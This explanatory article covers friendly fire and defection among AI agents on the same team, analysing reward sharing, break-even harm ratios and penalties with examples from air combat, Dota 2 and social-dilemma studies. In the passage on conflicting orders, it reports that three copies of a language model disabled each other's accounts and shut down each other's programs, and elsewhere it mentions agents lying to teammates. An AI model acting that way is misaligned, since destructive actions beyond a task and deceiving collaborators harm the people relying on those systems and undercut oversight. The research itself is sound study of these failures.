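# Friendly fire among artificial agents on the same team

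## What counts as friendly fire, and what a team of agents is rewarded for

Friendly fire among artificial agents is harm that one AI-controlled agent does to a teammate. For example, a simulated fighter aircraft might earn a point for each enemy it destroys. If a teammate flies between the aircraft and an enemy, the aircraft can fire anyway, destroy both the teammate and the enemy, and still earn its point.

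That case is an illustration, but its parts exist in a real simulator. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) built an air combat simulator in which a cannon covers a cone of space and destroys each aircraft inside it with a probability of 70% or 85%, depending on the type of aircraft firing. Their agents earned between 1 and 2 points for a kill and lost 2 points for destroying a friend. The trained agents still destroyed some friends during evaluation, which the researchers treat as inadvertent. The rewards support that interpretation, since a shot that destroyed one enemy and one friend would have earned zero points at best. Without the penalty, the same shot would have earned between 1 and 2 points.

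Friendly fire includes both accidentally shooting a teammate and shooting one for the shooter's own benefit. Friendly fire, betrayal or withheld help counts as defection only if it raises the agent's own score and lowers the team's result. Whether an act is defection therefore depends on what the agent's score measures.

### Agents, rewards and training

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and in most current systems that rule is a neural network. A reward is a number the designer assigns to an event, such as +1 for a kill. An episode is one complete run, such as a single match from start to finish.

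Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The agent plays many episodes, and the training program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) defines the agent's objective as maximising its cumulative reward. Most systems discount later rewards, so the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number below 1. Selmonaj and colleagues set γ at 0.95, which makes a penalty ten steps away count for about 60% of an immediate one. A harm that is penalised only later therefore counts for less than an equal gain received at once.

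*ML-Agents plays DodgeBall* (Berges, 2021) describes how agents learned to play a team game made by the software company Unity. Early in training, they threw balls mostly at random. After 40 million time steps, they aimed better but still wandered around until they ran into an opponent. After another 120 million, they were charging into enemy territory as a group, which nobody had programmed them to do. The agents trained by self-play, in which copies or earlier versions of an agent serve as its teammates and opponents, so their opponents improved as they did.

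A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that acts through tools or messages over many steps. Its behaviour has two sources, while the dodgeball player's has one. It has habits from its training, some of which reinforcement learning may have produced, and it has instructions that somebody gives it in ordinary words. While it works, it usually has no running score and pursues whatever its instructions tell it to achieve. According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, only three things distinguish one such agent from another: the underlying model, the scaffolding (the software around the model) and the context (the text the model has in front of it). Two copies of the same model can end up working against each other because their instructions differ.

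### The designer's aim and the agents' rewards

A team is a set of agents whose designer wants their joint result to be as good as possible, whatever reward each agent receives. The definition uses the designer's aim because the agents' rewards often reflect it poorly. In Farama Foundation's *Battle*, a simulated fight between two sides of 81 agents each, agents earn points for their own performance and nothing for their neighbours', which makes coordination difficult, according to the documentation. The agents on each side are still a team because their designer wants that side to win.

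Points of that kind are an individual reward, which an agent gets only for its own results. A team reward is one number, computed from the joint result, that every member receives. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses only a team reward in a five-against-five combat game: +1 for the winning team, -1 for the losing team and 0 for a draw. A kill moves the team towards the 20 points it needs, but the agent that made the kill gets nothing extra. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), a survival game in which agents gather food, craft tools and fight monsters, lets the experimenter choose either kind of reward. The paper also gives the standard argument for a team reward, that agents with identical rewards have every incentive to cooperate.

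Many designers combine individual and team rewards. In the elimination version of dodgeball, Berges gave the thrower 0.1 for each hit and the whole team +1 for a win or -1 for a loss. Small individual rewards help agents learn the basics, but each one can also encourage behavior that doesn't serve the designer's aim. Berges left out a reward for picking up balls because the agents might have concentrated on collecting them and neglected their opponents.

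A numerical example shows how much the two can differ. Aircraft A and B fly a mission together. Each can wait for a clear line of fire, or shoot through the other and reach its targets sooner. If both wait, each destroys three enemies. If only one shoots through the other, it destroys five and its damaged partner destroys none. If both shoot, they cripple each other early and each destroys one.

| Enemies destroyed | B waits | B shoots through A |
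|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 3, B 3 (team 6) | A 0, B 5 (team 5) |
| **A shoots through B** | A 5, B 0 (team 5) | A 1, B 1 (team 2) |

Suppose each aircraft earns a point for every enemy it destroys itself. If B waits, A earns 5 by shooting through B and 3 by waiting. If B shoots, A earns 1 by shooting back and 0 by waiting. Shooting earns A more points whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two agents that each maximise their own reward will therefore both shoot, which puts them in the bottom right corner with two enemies destroyed between them. Now suppose each aircraft receives the team's total instead. If B waits, A gets 6 by waiting and 5 by shooting. If B shoots, A gets 5 by waiting and 2 by shooting. Harming the partner is no longer the best choice for either aircraft, whatever the other does.

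When each agent is rewarded individually, this is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory. Agents do end up all defecting, even when they play repeatedly and can talk to each other, which should make cooperation easier. In one such game, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, lowering everyone's reward.

Whether team reward favours friendly fire depends on the size of the harm. When A shoots through B, A gains two kills and B loses three. If B lost only one, the team would destroy seven enemies instead of six, and team reward would favour the shot. That would be friendly fire without defection, a sacrifice justified by the team's score. Some games build such sacrifices into their rules. In Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues' *Pommerman* (2018), a research version of the console game Bomberman, a team of two wins if either member is left at the end.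 A designer who wants both members to survive cannot get that by rewarding only the win. Team reward removes the conflict between the agent and the team's score, but the score may still not capture what the designer wants. A single number, the sharing weight, can describe the mixtures between the two pure schemes.

### Four causes of the same harm

One agent may hurt another by accident, by defecting for gain, by free-riding, or because their orders conflict. A log of the harm does not show which of these was the cause, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful when applied to another.

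In an accident, the agent could not see the harm or could not predict it. Pommerman often creates these conditions. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent lays it and destroys any agent within reach, including the owner's partner. The team in *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) took second place among the learning agents in the first Pommerman team competition. The paper points out that an agent sees only the cells within four of its own, that another player may kick the bomb elsewhere before it explodes, and that it is often impossible to tell whose bomb went off. Sometimes the agent does not know what its partner has chosen. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a game in which two agents pick equipment and then fight a fire together. Two explosive devices put the fire out most effectively, but if one agent brings an explosive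 and the other an extinguisher, the debris can hit the agent with the extinguisher.

Agents can also withhold help by accident, even when it looks like hoarding. In the cooperative version of Craftax, only one agent, the Forager, can hunt for food and draw water, and it has to pass these on to the other two. Al Omari and colleagues watched fully trained agents and saw most of them die of thirst and hunger. All three agents shared every reward, so the Forager had nothing to gain by hoarding. The researchers attributed the failure to delay, because health falls many steps after an agent fails to fetch water and the training method could not link the loss to its cause. When they added a small immediate reward for keeping up stocks of food and water, the team's score rose noticeably.

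Preventing accidents requires better information, quicker feedback or a limit on the risky action. Gao and colleagues set such a limit by barring their agents from laying a bomb when a teammate was close. The reward in *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (2026) discourages robots from accidentally hitting allies while aiming at the enemy.

None of that helps against defection for gain, where an agent has good enough information and harms a teammate because it benefits from doing so. Better information about the teammate would only make the harm easier to carry out. The rewards in Farama Foundation's *Combined Arms*, a sister game of *Battle* in which agents can hit their own side, leave room for this. An agent earns 5 points for killing an opponent and loses 0.1 for any attack, with no further penalty if the target is a teammate. An agent that attacked a teammate to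 clear its path would lose a few tenths of a point, and one extra kill would make up for that many times over. Agents can also defect through the messages they send. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which one member of a trained cooperative team is replaced with an agent that maximises only its own reward. Where the agents compete for a limited pool of rewards, the researchers expected the newcomer to lie to the others about what it observed. The remedy for defection is to change the reward so that agents no longer gain from it.

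Free-riding means leaving the work to teammates while sharing in the reward. Shared rewards, which discourage defection, can encourage it. Gao and colleagues describe a Pommerman match in which one agent eliminates both opponents while its partner sits in a safe place. Both receive the reward for winning, so training reinforces the partner's idleness along with the useful behaviour. An agent that eliminates one opponent and then blows itself up is also rewarded if its partner eliminates the other. Selmonaj and colleagues may have seen the same problem when they added half of the teammate's reward to each aircraft's own. This scheme did worst in evaluation of the three they compared for their fighting agents. The more agile type of aircraft earned more than before, and the other type earned less. From these average rewards, the researchers suspected that some agents had become lazy, but they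 did not isolate the cause. The remedy for free-riding is to reward each agent for its own contribution, which is hard to measure when the result is joint.

When agents have conflicting orders, each may be doing exactly what somebody asked. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to move one piece of software from Python to another programming language, but gave each a different target language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable each other's accounts and run scripts that shut down each other's programs. The conflict began because the three instructions could not all be carried out, though the agents' methods were hostile and their behavior looks like defection from outside. Somebody has to reconcile the instructions or give the agents a way to stop and ask.

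A single incident can have more than one cause. Separating the causes takes controlled tests, such as changing the reward and checking whether the harm stops.

### Games in which teammates cannot hurt each other

Many games that researchers use to train and compare agents prevent teammates from damaging each other. *Battle* has the same reward values as *Combined Arms*, but the program does not register attacks on an agent's own side. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, the attack action can target only enemies. Fanti's team variants allow attacks only on agents outside the team.

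Such rules are a sensible design choice because they leave the agents less to learn. But they also make friendly fire impossible in these games. Its absence is therefore no evidence of how the same agents would behave if their shots could hit a teammate, since training never gave them a reason to hold fire.

Agents can still harm their own team when their shots don't damage teammates. In the game by Hawili and colleagues, one type of agent can trap an enemy for four turns, the longest stun available, but any damage to the enemy breaks the trap, so a teammate who shoots too soon frees the enemy. Agents also block one another's way, and a healer can heal the wrong ally or nobody. Testing whether agents will shoot a teammate requires a game where the shot does damage, such as Pommerman, *Combined Arms* or the cooperative version of Craftax.

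## Splitting reward between the individual and the team

An agent that gets only an individual reward loses nothing when it harms a teammate, but one that gets only a team reward has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. Many designers therefore mix the two. The best-known mixture comes from OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five heroes collect gold and experience, fight each other and try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five beat the world champions by two games to none in April 2019.

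Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how they set the rewards. Each hero first earned points for its own results, such as the gold it collected, and lost points for dying. The training program then calculated the reward that the hero learned from:

final reward = (1 − t) × own reward + t × team average

Here t is the sharing weight, a number from 0 to 1 that OpenAI called "team spirit". When t is 0, each hero learns only from its own reward, and when t is 1, all five heroes receive the team's average reward. That average includes the hero's own reward, so even when t is 1, a hero keeps a fifth of whatever it earns.

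### How much harm pays at a given sharing weight

Suppose an agent on a team of n can do something that raises its own reward by g and lowers a teammate's by h. The team's total changes by g − h, so the act hurts the team whenever h is larger than g. The agent's final reward changes by

(1 − t)g + t(g − h)/n

The first term is the part of the gain that the agent keeps outright. The second is its share of the change in the team average. Setting the sum to zero and solving for h/g gives the break-even harm ratio, the harm per unit of own gain at which the act stops paying:

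h/g = 1 + n(1 − t)/t

Under OpenAI's reward values, a hero lost 1 point for dying and earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold. The last column below uses only those two values to convert the ratio into the amount of gold a hero would have to gain before letting a teammate die became worthwhile.

| Sharing weight (team of five) | Break-even harm ratio | Gold that outweighs a teammate's death |
|---|---|---|
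| 0 | no limit | any amount |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 167 |

In a real match, the teammate who died would also lose health, and the team would lose a fighter, so the true amounts would be higher. But the rows differ widely. At a weight of 0.3, which sounds like a fair amount of sharing, an agent still benefits from an act that makes its teammate lose twelve times what the agent gains.

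The ratio also rises with team size, because the average spreads a single teammate's loss over everybody. At a weight of 0.8, the ratio is 1.5 for a pair and 2.25 for a team of five, and it would be about 21 for the 81 agents on one side of *Battle*. A designer who wants a particular ratio k can set t to n/(n + k − 1). A ratio of 2 requires a weight of 0.83 on a team of five and 0.99 on a team of 81.

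Partial sharing can also lead one agent to exploit the other. In the earlier example with two aircraft, if B waits, A gains two kills by shooting through B and B loses three, a ratio of 1.5. If B shoots, A gains one kill by shooting back and B loses four, a ratio of 4. For a team of two, the break-even ratio is 1.5 at a weight of 0.8 and 4 at a weight of 0.4. Both aircraft therefore do best to wait above 0.8 and to shoot below 0.4. Between those weights, each does best to shoot if the other waits and to wait if the other shoots. Agents that learn at such a weight may settle into a pattern in which one always shoots and the other always waits, and the team gets five kills instead of the six it would get if both waited.

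Another common rule gives each agent its own reward plus a fraction r of each teammate's. The same act then changes the agent's reward by g − rh, so the break-even harm ratio is 1/r, whatever the size of the team. The air combat scheme that added half of the teammate's reward had a ratio of 2. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a cooking game for two agents in which the cook receives 4.5 points for placing an ingredient and the agent that supplies the ingredients receives a third as much, 1.5 points, so the ratio is 3. Two rules with the same ratio rank such acts in the same order and differ only in the size of the rewards.

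The calculation assumes that harming a teammate lowers its reward immediately. If the loss comes ten steps later, the effective ratio for a team of five with a weight of 0.8 rises from 2.25 to about 3.8, at the air combat simulator's discount factor of 0.95. Some harm never lowers the teammate's own reward. A scout that earns no points for scouting loses none when a teammate disables it, so sharing reward protects the scout only to the extent that the others earn less later.

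### Rewards for beating teammates

A designer might reward agents for outperforming their teammates to make them work harder, but this can also give them a reason to harm each other. Suppose each agent on a team of five receives its own score minus the average score of the other four. If it does 10 points of harm to one teammate, that average falls by 2.5, and the agent's reward rises by 2.5 even though its own score hasn't changed. Its reward would still rise if doing the harm lowered its own score by less than 2.5 points.

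An agent that receives only its own score is less dangerous than one given the relative reward. It will harm a teammate when that brings it some gain, but harm by itself earns it nothing. The relative reward subtracts teammates' scores, so more harm always earns the agent more, and there is no break-even ratio. The incentive is stronger on small teams, such as a team of two, where the agent would collect the full 10 points.

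Berner and colleagues subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. This gave heroes a reason to hurt opponents but didn't change the incentives between teammates.

A prize for finishing first also gives agents a reason to harm their teammates, but only when the harm might change the order in which they finish. The economist Edward Lazear analysed this problem among employees in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). Workers who compete for a promotion can improve their chances by working harder or by sabotaging a rival, and a larger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's strengthens both incentives. Lazear concluded that a firm may do better with more equal pay where its workers can damage each other's results. Similarly, if sabotage raises an artificial agent's chance of a prize by 10 percentage points, it is worth a tenth of the prize to that agent.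 Halving the prize halves that value, but it also halves the reward for honest effort.

### Shared results and private costs

Economists found a different problem in teams that share everything they produce. Bengt Holmström's 1982 work concerns moral hazard, which arises when people can slack off unnoticed and leave others to bear part of the loss. According to the summary in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026), he found that self-interested team members will all shirk if they split the output equally but each bears the full burden of their own effort.

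When a team splits its reward equally among n members, each member receives only 1/n of what their effort adds. On a team of five, a member who idles to save effort worth 1 unit of reward still comes out ahead if the team loses less than 5.

This is consistent with the break-even ratio of 1 at full sharing because OpenAI's formula averages everything in the heroes' rewards, including losses, whereas the members of Holmström's team share the output but bear their own costs. Yu and Pant see the same arrangement in teams of AI coding agents, where all the agents benefit if the system succeeds but each bears its own computing costs. A designer who penalizes each agent individually for the fuel, ammunition or computing time it uses recreates Holmström's problem, even with a sharing weight of 1 on everything else. Sharing those penalties across the whole team avoids it. Free-riding can still appear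 because a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn what its own work achieved.

### Why OpenAI began with little sharing

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted full sharing, so that each hero would act for the success of the whole team. But they started OpenAI Five at a weight of 0.3 and raised it to 1.0 over ten months. They then trained a second system, Rerun, using the final version of their code. They started Rerun at 0.3 as well and began raising the weight to 0.8 on the thirteenth day. They planned to raise it to 1.0 later, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five's skill before they got that far.

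By the end of its training, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This result doesn't show that 0.8 works better than 1.0, because OpenAI Five had trained through more than twenty changes to the game, the software and the neural network, and Rerun had not.

To isolate the effect of the sharing weight, the researchers ran a separate experiment comparing early training at different weights. They measured skill in TrueSkill, a rating calculated from wins and losses. A player that acts at random has a rating of 0, a simple hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. Agents with a weight of 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but those with a weight of 0.5 reached 150 and 175 sooner. The researchers expected a weight of 1.0 to do best later in training, but the experiment stopped too early to test that.

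Their explanation was that a low weight gives each hero a clearer signal. When a hero also receives a share of four teammates' rewards, a good shot that coincides with a teammate's death can look like a mistake. A beginner must learn to move and fight before teamwork can matter much, and it learns those skills best from its own results.

This problem is closely tied to the break-even ratio. Assume that the teammates' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts. Then the effect of an agent's own success on its final reward, relative to the typical size of the disturbance from its teammates, equals the break-even harm ratio divided by √(n − 1). For a team of five, this is 6.3 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.5 at full sharing. On these assumptions, raising the weight makes harm less profitable but makes the effect of the agent's own work harder to detect by the same factor. That is a good argument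 for raising the weight during training, as OpenAI did, once the agents have learned the basic skills.

OpenAI's experiment measured skill with TrueSkill, which depends only on who wins, not on whether teammates harm one another. The researchers did not report how often heroes abandoned or hindered one another at each weight, so it is unknown whether the heroes defected at 0.3 or stopped doing so at 0.8.

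The sharing weight may have affected more than the speed of learning. The Divine Rapier, a powerful item in Dota 2, drops when its owner dies, and allies or enemies can then pick it up. When Rerun's agents began using it, their skill fell. The researchers repeated the training without the item, and skill kept rising. OpenAI Five had shown no such decline, and the researchers suspected this was because they had introduced the item only after raising the sharing weight to 1. They suggested that an item that changes hands makes rewards more variable, but did not propose that heroes were competing with teammates for it.

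### How much sharing is enough

OpenAI chose its weights by trial and judgement. Later researchers have tried to calculate the least sharing that removes the incentive to defect. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) looked for the largest share of reward that each agent can keep for itself while cooperation remains its best choice, whatever the others do. In their basic scheme, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among its teammates.

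Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever its partner does, an agent gains 1 by defecting and reduces its partner's reward by 3, so cooperation is the better choice when the break-even harm ratio is below 3. With two agents, this happens when each keeps less than three quarters of its own reward, which corresponds to a sharing weight above 0.5 in OpenAI's formula.

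When the benefit of each agent's cooperation is spread evenly over all its teammates, the share of reward that agents can keep shrinks as the team grows. In this game the share is 3/(n + 2), or three fifths for three agents and a quarter for ten. It shrinks because each agent has to divide what it gives away among more teammates. The temptation is no greater on a large team, and the break-even ratio is 3 at every team size.

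Sharing reward equally with the whole team can be wasteful. Willis and colleagues also placed the agents in a ring, where each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. Each agent can then keep three quarters of its reward, however large the ring, if it gives the other quarter to the one teammate whose actions affect it. In a version where every agent affects every other but the effect halves with each step round the ring, each can keep at least three sevenths. This suggests that in a squadron of aircraft, a pilot's reward should include the results of the teammates it might hit, instead of an average over the whole squadron. The advantage over equal sharing disappears if one agent deals with everyone, because that agent needs a reason to treat all of its teammates well. The share it can keep then falls as the team grows, just as it does under equal sharing.

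The researchers find the cheapest arrangement with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. The program needs the payoffs for every combination of actions. Computing time roughly tripled with each added agent and reached 86 seconds for seventeen agents.

Equal sharing also leaves a coordination problem that no choice of weight can solve. In one three-agent game, the team does best when exactly two agents cooperate. With enough equal sharing, each of the three possible arrangements is stable, but the rewards don't determine which agent should be the one that doesn't cooperate. Someone has to assign the roles or give the agents unequal shares.

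No such table exists for a game that lasts thousands of steps, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the threshold by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents on individual rewards alone, adding players one at a time, to encourage selfish habits. They then increased reward sharing in steps and looked for the smallest amount at which the total reward was statistically no worse than the best they measured. They used five training runs for each game, with a separate neural network for each agent.

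Two of the games had seven agents and a clear conflict of interest. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back faster when more apples remain in the patch, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. With up to four agents, individual reward was enough to preserve the patches. With five or more, the agents ate everything and all ended up worse off. In Clean Up, apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and agents get no direct reward for cleaning.

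| Break-even harm ratio | Equivalent sharing weight | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 2.5 | 0.82 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 1.67 | 0.91 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Commons Harvest, total reward nearly doubled when the ratio fell from 3 to 2.5, and further sharing brought no improvement. Clean Up did best with slightly more sharing, at a ratio of 2. Before agents shared rewards in that game, three of them cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others collected.

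In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, more sharing slightly lowered the total reward, which is a reason not to add sharing by default. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones reward everybody. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent does well in the long run by eating the green ones, because mushrooms spread when eaten, so there was no conflict between private gain and the common good for sharing to resolve. Agents that trained without the gradual addition of players failed to discover this, because the benefit arrives only after a long delay.

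### Where less than full sharing did better

Full sharing removes the conflict between agents, but learning agents can still earn more when they share only part of their reward. Willis and colleagues took a new set of agents that had previously played only alone and trained them with different amounts of sharing. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, agents at the estimated threshold earned more than those on a full team reward. The researchers attribute this to the clearer signal agents get when they keep more of their own reward.

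In that comparison, agents that shared slightly less reward than the threshold also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. The researchers still recommend the threshold because it had also been enough to make agents cooperate after they had learned to act selfishly. Agents already trained on individual rewards may therefore need a higher sharing weight than agents trained from scratch.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a larger difference in a six-agent version of the river-cleaning game. They divided the agents into three pairs and made each agent's reward a weighted sum of its own results, the average of its pair and the average of all six. They called these weights the agent's credo and tried all 21 combinations in steps of 0.2, with eight training runs for each.

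Agents with purely individual rewards earned least. When each agent's reward was the average across all six, the group earned 230.3 per agent in an episode. Shifting 0.2 of the weight to each agent's own results raised earnings to 305.5, an increase of 33%. Under full sharing, four agents had become cleaners and only two picked apples. The cleaners received enough from the two pickers that they had little reason to try anything else. A small individual reward led two of the cleaners to switch to picking, and the remaining two cleaned enough for four pickers.

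That mixture has a break-even harm ratio of 2.5, at the top of the range of 2 to 2.5 that Willis and colleagues estimated for their version of the game. The agreement is encouraging but loose. Radke and colleagues varied the mix of individual and full-team reward in steps of 0.2, and the neighbouring mixtures have ratios of 1 and 5, so the best value might lie anywhere between them. The best ratio also depends on the game. If a team's most tempting act harms a teammate by 1.5 for every 1 the agent gains, the team needs a ratio below 1.5.

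Sharing within pairs worked almost as well. Agents that put 0.2 of the weight on themselves and 0.8 on their pair earned 299.4, although the other four agents' results did not count toward their rewards. Two of the pairs split the work between a cleaner and a picker, which supplied enough clean water for everyone. When agents put 0.4 on themselves and 0.6 on their pair, only one pair divided the work properly, and earnings fell to 249.8. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, also found that six agents earned more when they shared rewards equally within three pairs or two groups of three than when they shared everything among all six or nothing.

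Small groups are risky where agents can hurt each other, because an agent loses nothing when it harms someone outside its group. Radke and colleagues tested this with thirty agents that met at random to play the prisoner's dilemma and knew which group their partner belonged to. An agent that cooperated gave up 1 unit of reward to give its partner 2, 5 or 10. The researchers examined the benefits of 2 and 5 in detail. With five groups of six, agents cooperated within their own group at both levels. They defected against outsiders when the benefit was 2 but cooperated with them when it was 5, although the researchers calculated that defecting would have earned more reward.

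For a designer who wants all thirty agents to do well, the first outcome is defection within the team. The second is good, but it may not last. The paper on credo suggests that steady rewards from within the group taught the agents to cooperate in general. But the incentive to defect against outsiders remained, and the agents could discover it with more training or a different learning method.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, give a theoretical reason why a moderate amount of sharing can be best. In their example, an agent must visit one place, which earns nothing, before any agent can collect a reward somewhere else. If agents share rewards, the visitor gets something when a teammate collects, and having more teammates makes that more likely. Sharing therefore helps agents learn useful jobs that earn no reward directly.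 As the group grows, however, the team's average reward depends less on what any one agent does. Eventually all of an agent's actions appear to bring about the same reward, so the agent can't learn from it which actions are better.

In all of these games, defection means leaving a job to others, taking too much of a common resource or refusing to cooperate with a partner, so the experiments do not show at which weight agents would stop shooting each other. A designer can use the break-even ratio to apply the results to friendly fire if they can estimate how much the agent would gain from a harmful act and how much its teammates would lose. Acts just above a ratio of 1 matter least, since the team loses only slightly more than the agent gains. It can be reasonable to allow those acts in exchange for a clearer learning signal.

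### Rewards in current language-model teams

Developers who train language-model agents together now face the same choice. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each agent a weighted team reward plus a local reward. In its simplest version, the team reward is 1 if the team completes the task and 0 if it fails, and the local reward only checks that the agent's output has a valid format. Such a local reward gives agents little reason to defect, because an agent seldom has to hurt a teammate to format its output correctly.

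*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the opposite choice, in which every agent learns from one collective reward, with no separate credit for its own part. Few of the other methods it reviews do this. Most either train only the planning agent or estimate each agent's contribution. The paper also cites earlier results in StarCraft, where agents that shared one neural network and trained only on the team reward did as well as agents trained with more elaborate methods.

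Those results limit where the case for partial sharing applies. Both Willis and colleagues and Radke and colleagues trained agents that each learned only from their own experience. When all the agents use one network, every agent's experience improves the same policy, which may make up for a weaker signal. A common network does not remove the problem entirely, since OpenAI's five heroes ran on copies of one network and still learned faster at first when they shared little of their reward.

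A sharing weight of 1 also assumes that the designer wants to maximize the average of the agents' rewards, which is not the case for a team that has to find one correct answer. *s$^3$* (2026) rewards a team of language models if at least one member reaches the right answer. Averaging the members' scores would encourage the models to solve the problem separately and then debate until they agree, when the team might do better by dividing the work. The method also deducts up to a quarter of the reward for the text that the models generate. It bases the deduction on the team's total, so no model can improve its own reward by leaving the work that takes the most text to another. It applies the deduction only when the team succeeds, because a failing team could otherwise gain by giving up early.

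## Penalties and action limits that protect teammates

Sharing reward gives an agent a stake in everything its teammates gain or lose. A designer who knows in advance which act is dangerous, such as firing through a teammate, can also address that act directly. The simplest remedy is to deduct points from the agent that does the harm. Other options are to deduct points from the victim, remove the dangerous action from the agent's choices, or switch off damage between teammates in the simulator.

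### How large a penalty must be

Suppose an agent with an individual reward gains g by harming a teammate, and the training program traces the harm to that agent with probability p. If the program then deducts a penalty P, the agent's expected gain is g − pP, so the act stops paying when

P > g/p

For a gain of 1 and a probability p of 0.25, the penalty must be above 4. In a simulator that records who fired each shot, p is 1. This probability is lower when several agents could have caused the same damage, or when the program checks only some episodes.

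The program may also penalize an agent for harm it did not cause. If this happens with probability f, a well-behaved agent still loses fP on average, so causing harm raises its expected penalty by only (p − f)P. To deter harm, P must exceed g/(p − f). With f at 0.05, the threshold in the example rises from 4 to 5. If the program penalizes innocent and guilty agents equally often, no penalty, however large, will deter harm.

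A delayed penalty must be even larger, because training discounts later rewards. The table gives the penalty that cancels an immediate gain of 1 when the program never blames an innocent agent.

| Chance of tracing the harm | Penalty at once | Ten steps later, discount factor 0.95 | Ten steps later, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6.7 | 11.5 |

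These figures apply when the act is certain to harm the teammate. More often, an agent takes a shot that might hit a friend. Let a be the chance that the shot destroys an enemy, b the chance that it destroys a friend, and g the reward for killing an enemy. If the program traces every friendly kill, the shot raises the agent's expected reward whenever b/a is below g/P. Therefore, a designer who wants agents to hold fire unless they are at least twenty times as likely to destroy an enemy as a friend needs a penalty twenty times the reward for killing an enemy.

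### Charging the shooter and the victim

The air combat study by Selmonaj and colleagues compared penalizing only the shooter for friendly fire with penalizing the victim as well. Its base reward gives 1 to 2 points for a kill and deducts 2 for destroying a friend, 2 for being shot down by an enemy, and 5 for leaving the map. The researchers chose these values so that a failure would outweigh a kill. For example, an aircraft that destroys two enemies and then flies off the map ends with a negative score.

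An aircraft gets a larger reward for killing an enemy from behind than from the front. As printed, the formula also increases the reward when the aircraft has less ammunition left, which gives the aircraft a small incentive to fire often.

With a penalty of 2 and a kill worth 1 to 2, the exchange rate lies between a half and 1. An aircraft in the worst position gains from a shot if it is less than half as likely to destroy a friend as an enemy, and one in the best position gains if the friend is even slightly less likely to be destroyed than the enemy. The penalty removes any gain from a shot that is sure to destroy one of each, but it leaves many risky shots worth taking. Some of the friendly kills in the study may have been accidents resulting from such shots. The calculation leaves out the help that a surviving partner would have given later.

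The 2-point penalty dates from an earlier version of the project, described in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023). That version penalized a fighting aircraft for shooting down a friend but deducted nothing when an enemy shot it down. The 2025 reward also deducted 2 points from an aircraft destroyed by an enemy, but nothing from one destroyed by its partner.

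The researchers also tested a variant that closes the gap by deducting 2 points from the victim of friendly fire as well. They trained each scheme in two-against-two fights and evaluated it over 1,000 episodes. The scripted opponents flew towards the nearest aircraft, with occasional random escapes, and carried 400 cannon shots each, compared with 200 for each agent. The schemes differed clearly in the evaluation, though not in their training rewards.

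Penalizing the victim reduced friendly kills. Kills of enemies and losses to enemies also fell slightly. Draws, in which both sides still had an aircraft when time ran out, became notably more common.

The way the networks learned may explain this caution. Every team of two contained one aircraft of each type, and each type had its own neural network, apart from one shared layer. The victim's penalty therefore mainly trained the victim's network. It could teach an aircraft to stay away from its partner's guns, but it gave the shooter little extra reason to hold fire. Aircraft that keep their distance will shoot each other less, but they may also find it harder to finish off an enemy together.

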